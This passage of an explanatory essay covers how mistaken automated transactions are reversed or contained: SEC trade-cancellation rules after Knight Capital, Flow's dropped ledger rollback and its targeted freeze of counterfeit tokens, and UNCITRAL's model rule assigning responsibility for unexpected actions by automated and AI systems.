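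Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chair, refused to cancel more trades than the rules allowed. She saw no good reason to "socialize the losses" from Knight's mistakes, as quoted in Financial Planning's *Schapiro*. Cancelling everything would have voided the valid trades of people who had done nothing wrong, some of whom had probably already resold the shares. Knight's shareholders lost 70% of their equity, and other firms had to rescue the company. The SEC later fined Knight $12 million for inadequate controls.

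### The rule that applies now

The exchanges have since shifted most of the protection to before a trade happens. Limit Up-Limit Down sets a range around a stock's recent average price and blocks trades outside it. In 2022 the exchanges made their temporary cancellation rules permanent and narrowed them. NYSE Arca's proposal in the Federal Register (2022) limited reviews during the core trading session, and MIAX Pearl (2022) noted that the SEC had approved the Cboe BZX exchange's proposal to make its version permanent.

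Under the revised rule, an exchange normally cannot review a trade made during the core session. An exchange's filing, published by the SEC, lists exceptions, including stocks that Limit Up-Limit Down does not cover. The exchange still uses numerical thresholds for those stocks.

The change is sensible because nobody can rely on a trade that never happened. But it would have done little for Knight, because a price range does not limit how many shares a firm can buy within it. A company that lets an agent trade needs its own limits on order size and total position.

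### Flow's plan to rewind its blockchain

An exchange can cancel selected trades, while the operators of a blockchain can restore the entire ledger to an earlier state. This is like restoring a company's database from a backup, except that outsiders may already have paid money based on the transactions being erased.

Flow, a blockchain, considered rewinding its ledger after an attacker began counterfeiting tokens late on 26 December 2025, Pacific time. According to Flow's post-mortem (2026), the attacker exploited a flaw that made the software copy tokens instead of moving them. The counterfeits included almost 88 billion FLOW, the network's own currency. The first warning came about two hours after the attack began. The validators, the independent operators who run the network, took almost four more hours to stop it. By then about $3.9 million had left through bridges, services that move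 value between blockchains.

Restoring a copy of Flow's ledger from before the attack would have removed the counterfeits and about six hours of everyone else's transactions. Bridge operators, developers and lawyers warned that the rollback would do more damage than the attack, according to *Flow Reverses Rollback Plan After Developer Backlash Over $3.9M Exploit Response*. A bridge keeps records on two blockchains, and rewinding one does not change the other.

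Suppose Ana has 100 tokens on Flow and uses a bridge to move them to Ethereum, another blockchain. The bridge locks the 100 tokens on Flow and gives Ana 100 new tokens on Ethereum, each of which she can exchange for a locked one. Flow then rewinds to a point before the transfer.

| | Before the transfer | After the transfer | After the rewind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's tokens on Flow | 100 | 0 | 100 |
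| Tokens locked by the bridge on Flow | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Ana's tokens on Ethereum | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Ana now has 200 tokens, but nothing backs the 100 on Ethereum. If she sells those, the buyer or the bridge bears the loss. If someone else moved money from Ethereum to Flow, the rewind erases the tokens they received on Flow, but the bridge's records on Ethereum still show that it has paid them.

Cryptocurrency exchanges face the same danger. A customer might deposit tokens, sell them for dollars and withdraw the dollars to a bank. A rewind would then take the tokens from the exchange and return them to the customer, who would still have the dollars. A rewind also would not have recovered the $3.9 million, which was already on other blockchains.

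Alex Smirnov, the founder of the bridge company deBridge, confirmed that Flow had abandoned the rewind by Monday 29 December. Flow describes the rewind as one of several options it considered, not as a decision it reversed. But it has also promised to distinguish proposals from final decisions more clearly, which suggests that its partners had reason to be confused.

### Removing only the counterfeit tokens

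Flow chose a narrower remedy that kept the legitimate transactions:

1. The validators restarted part of the network on 29 December and froze 1,060 accounts linked to the counterfeits, less than 0.01% of the total.
2. They temporarily gave a group called the Community Governance Council the power to take counterfeit tokens from the frozen accounts and destroy them.
3. On 2 January they reopened the rest of the network, and the council continued removing counterfeits there.
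4. Once the recovery is complete, the validators are to withdraw the council's powers.

This remedy also affected innocent people, because most of the frozen accounts belonged to users who had swapped ordinary tokens for counterfeit ones on exchanges. Many regained access within a day of the restart, but others had to wait for the final checks. Flow also planned to use recovered proceeds and its foundation's money to repair the token pools that the attacker had traded against.

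Flow reports that it isolated 98.7% of the counterfeit tokens still outstanding. Almost all of those tokens had never left the attacker's accounts, so the figure doesn't measure how much of people's losses was recovered. Of the 1.09 billion counterfeit FLOW sent to exchanges, three exchanges had returned 484 million, or 44%, by 6 January. The council also recovered about $559,000 that the attacker had obtained in trades and not moved. It could not recover the $3.9 million that had left through bridges, which the attacker had laundered.

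The total loss was probably higher than $3.9 million. Flow gives that figure for the confirmed damage and argues that freezes by exchanges prevented losses to the wider market. But its timeline shows heavy selling of counterfeit FLOW on exchanges about 90 minutes after the attack began, and it lists Binance's deposits as "partially frozen". People who bought FLOW or already held it may have lost money as the price fell.

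Freezing accounts could also help after an AI agent's mistake, but only if the system's operators have the power to do it and agree to use it. Flow could identify tokens that should never have existed, whereas an agent's mistaken payment uses genuine tokens that the recipient may have a good claim to keep.

### The UN's model rule for unexpected actions

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) has proposed a rule for when the contract does not settle the matter. The rule is part of its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it adopted in July 2024 and published with a guide for lawmakers (UNCITRAL, 2025). A model law is a template and has no force until a country enacts it.

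Article 7 first determines whose action it was. If the parties have agreed on a way to decide this, their agreement applies. Otherwise, the action belongs to the person who used the system for that purpose, and an unexpected result alone does not relieve that person of responsibility.

Article 8 then limits when the other party can rely on the action. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the other party cannot do so if both of these conditions hold:

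- The system's user could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it.

As with the stock exchange thresholds, an absurd price is easier to challenge than a wrong quantity. If an agent offers to sell a $50,000 machine for $50, a dealer who accepts should realise that something has gone wrong, so the seller would have a strong case for refusing to deliver. If an agent orders 100 machines at the normal price when its user wanted ten, the supplier may have no reason to suspect a mistake, and the user would probably have to pay.

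The rule covers both deterministic programs and AI systems whose output varies, so it avoids some of the difficulty of working out what a programmer intended. It does not cover a person's own typing errors, which section 10 of UETA addresses. The first condition may become harder to meet as people learn more about agents. For example, a user who has read the developer's warning that an agent sometimes orders the wrong quantity can hardly call such an order unexpected.

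It is uncertain whether Article 8 would have changed the result in Quoine's case. Pulsar and Tomita could not reasonably have expected to pay 250 times the market rate. B2C2 didn't know about the trades when they happened, but a court might decide that anyone offering such a price should expect only a mistaken buyer to accept it. Even then, B2C2 could argue that the word "irreversible" in Quoine's terms was an agreement to the contrary.

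Countries can adopt the model law without Article 8, because some drafters feared the article would interfere with existing contract law and trade practices. Article 8 also allows agreed procedures, including a trading platform's rules for reversing erroneous trades. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are drafting standard terms that businesses could use for automated contracts (*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, 2026).

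The article covers only the two parties to a contract. If the dealer has already resold the $50 machine to a customer who didn't know about the mistake, whether the customer can keep it depends on other law.
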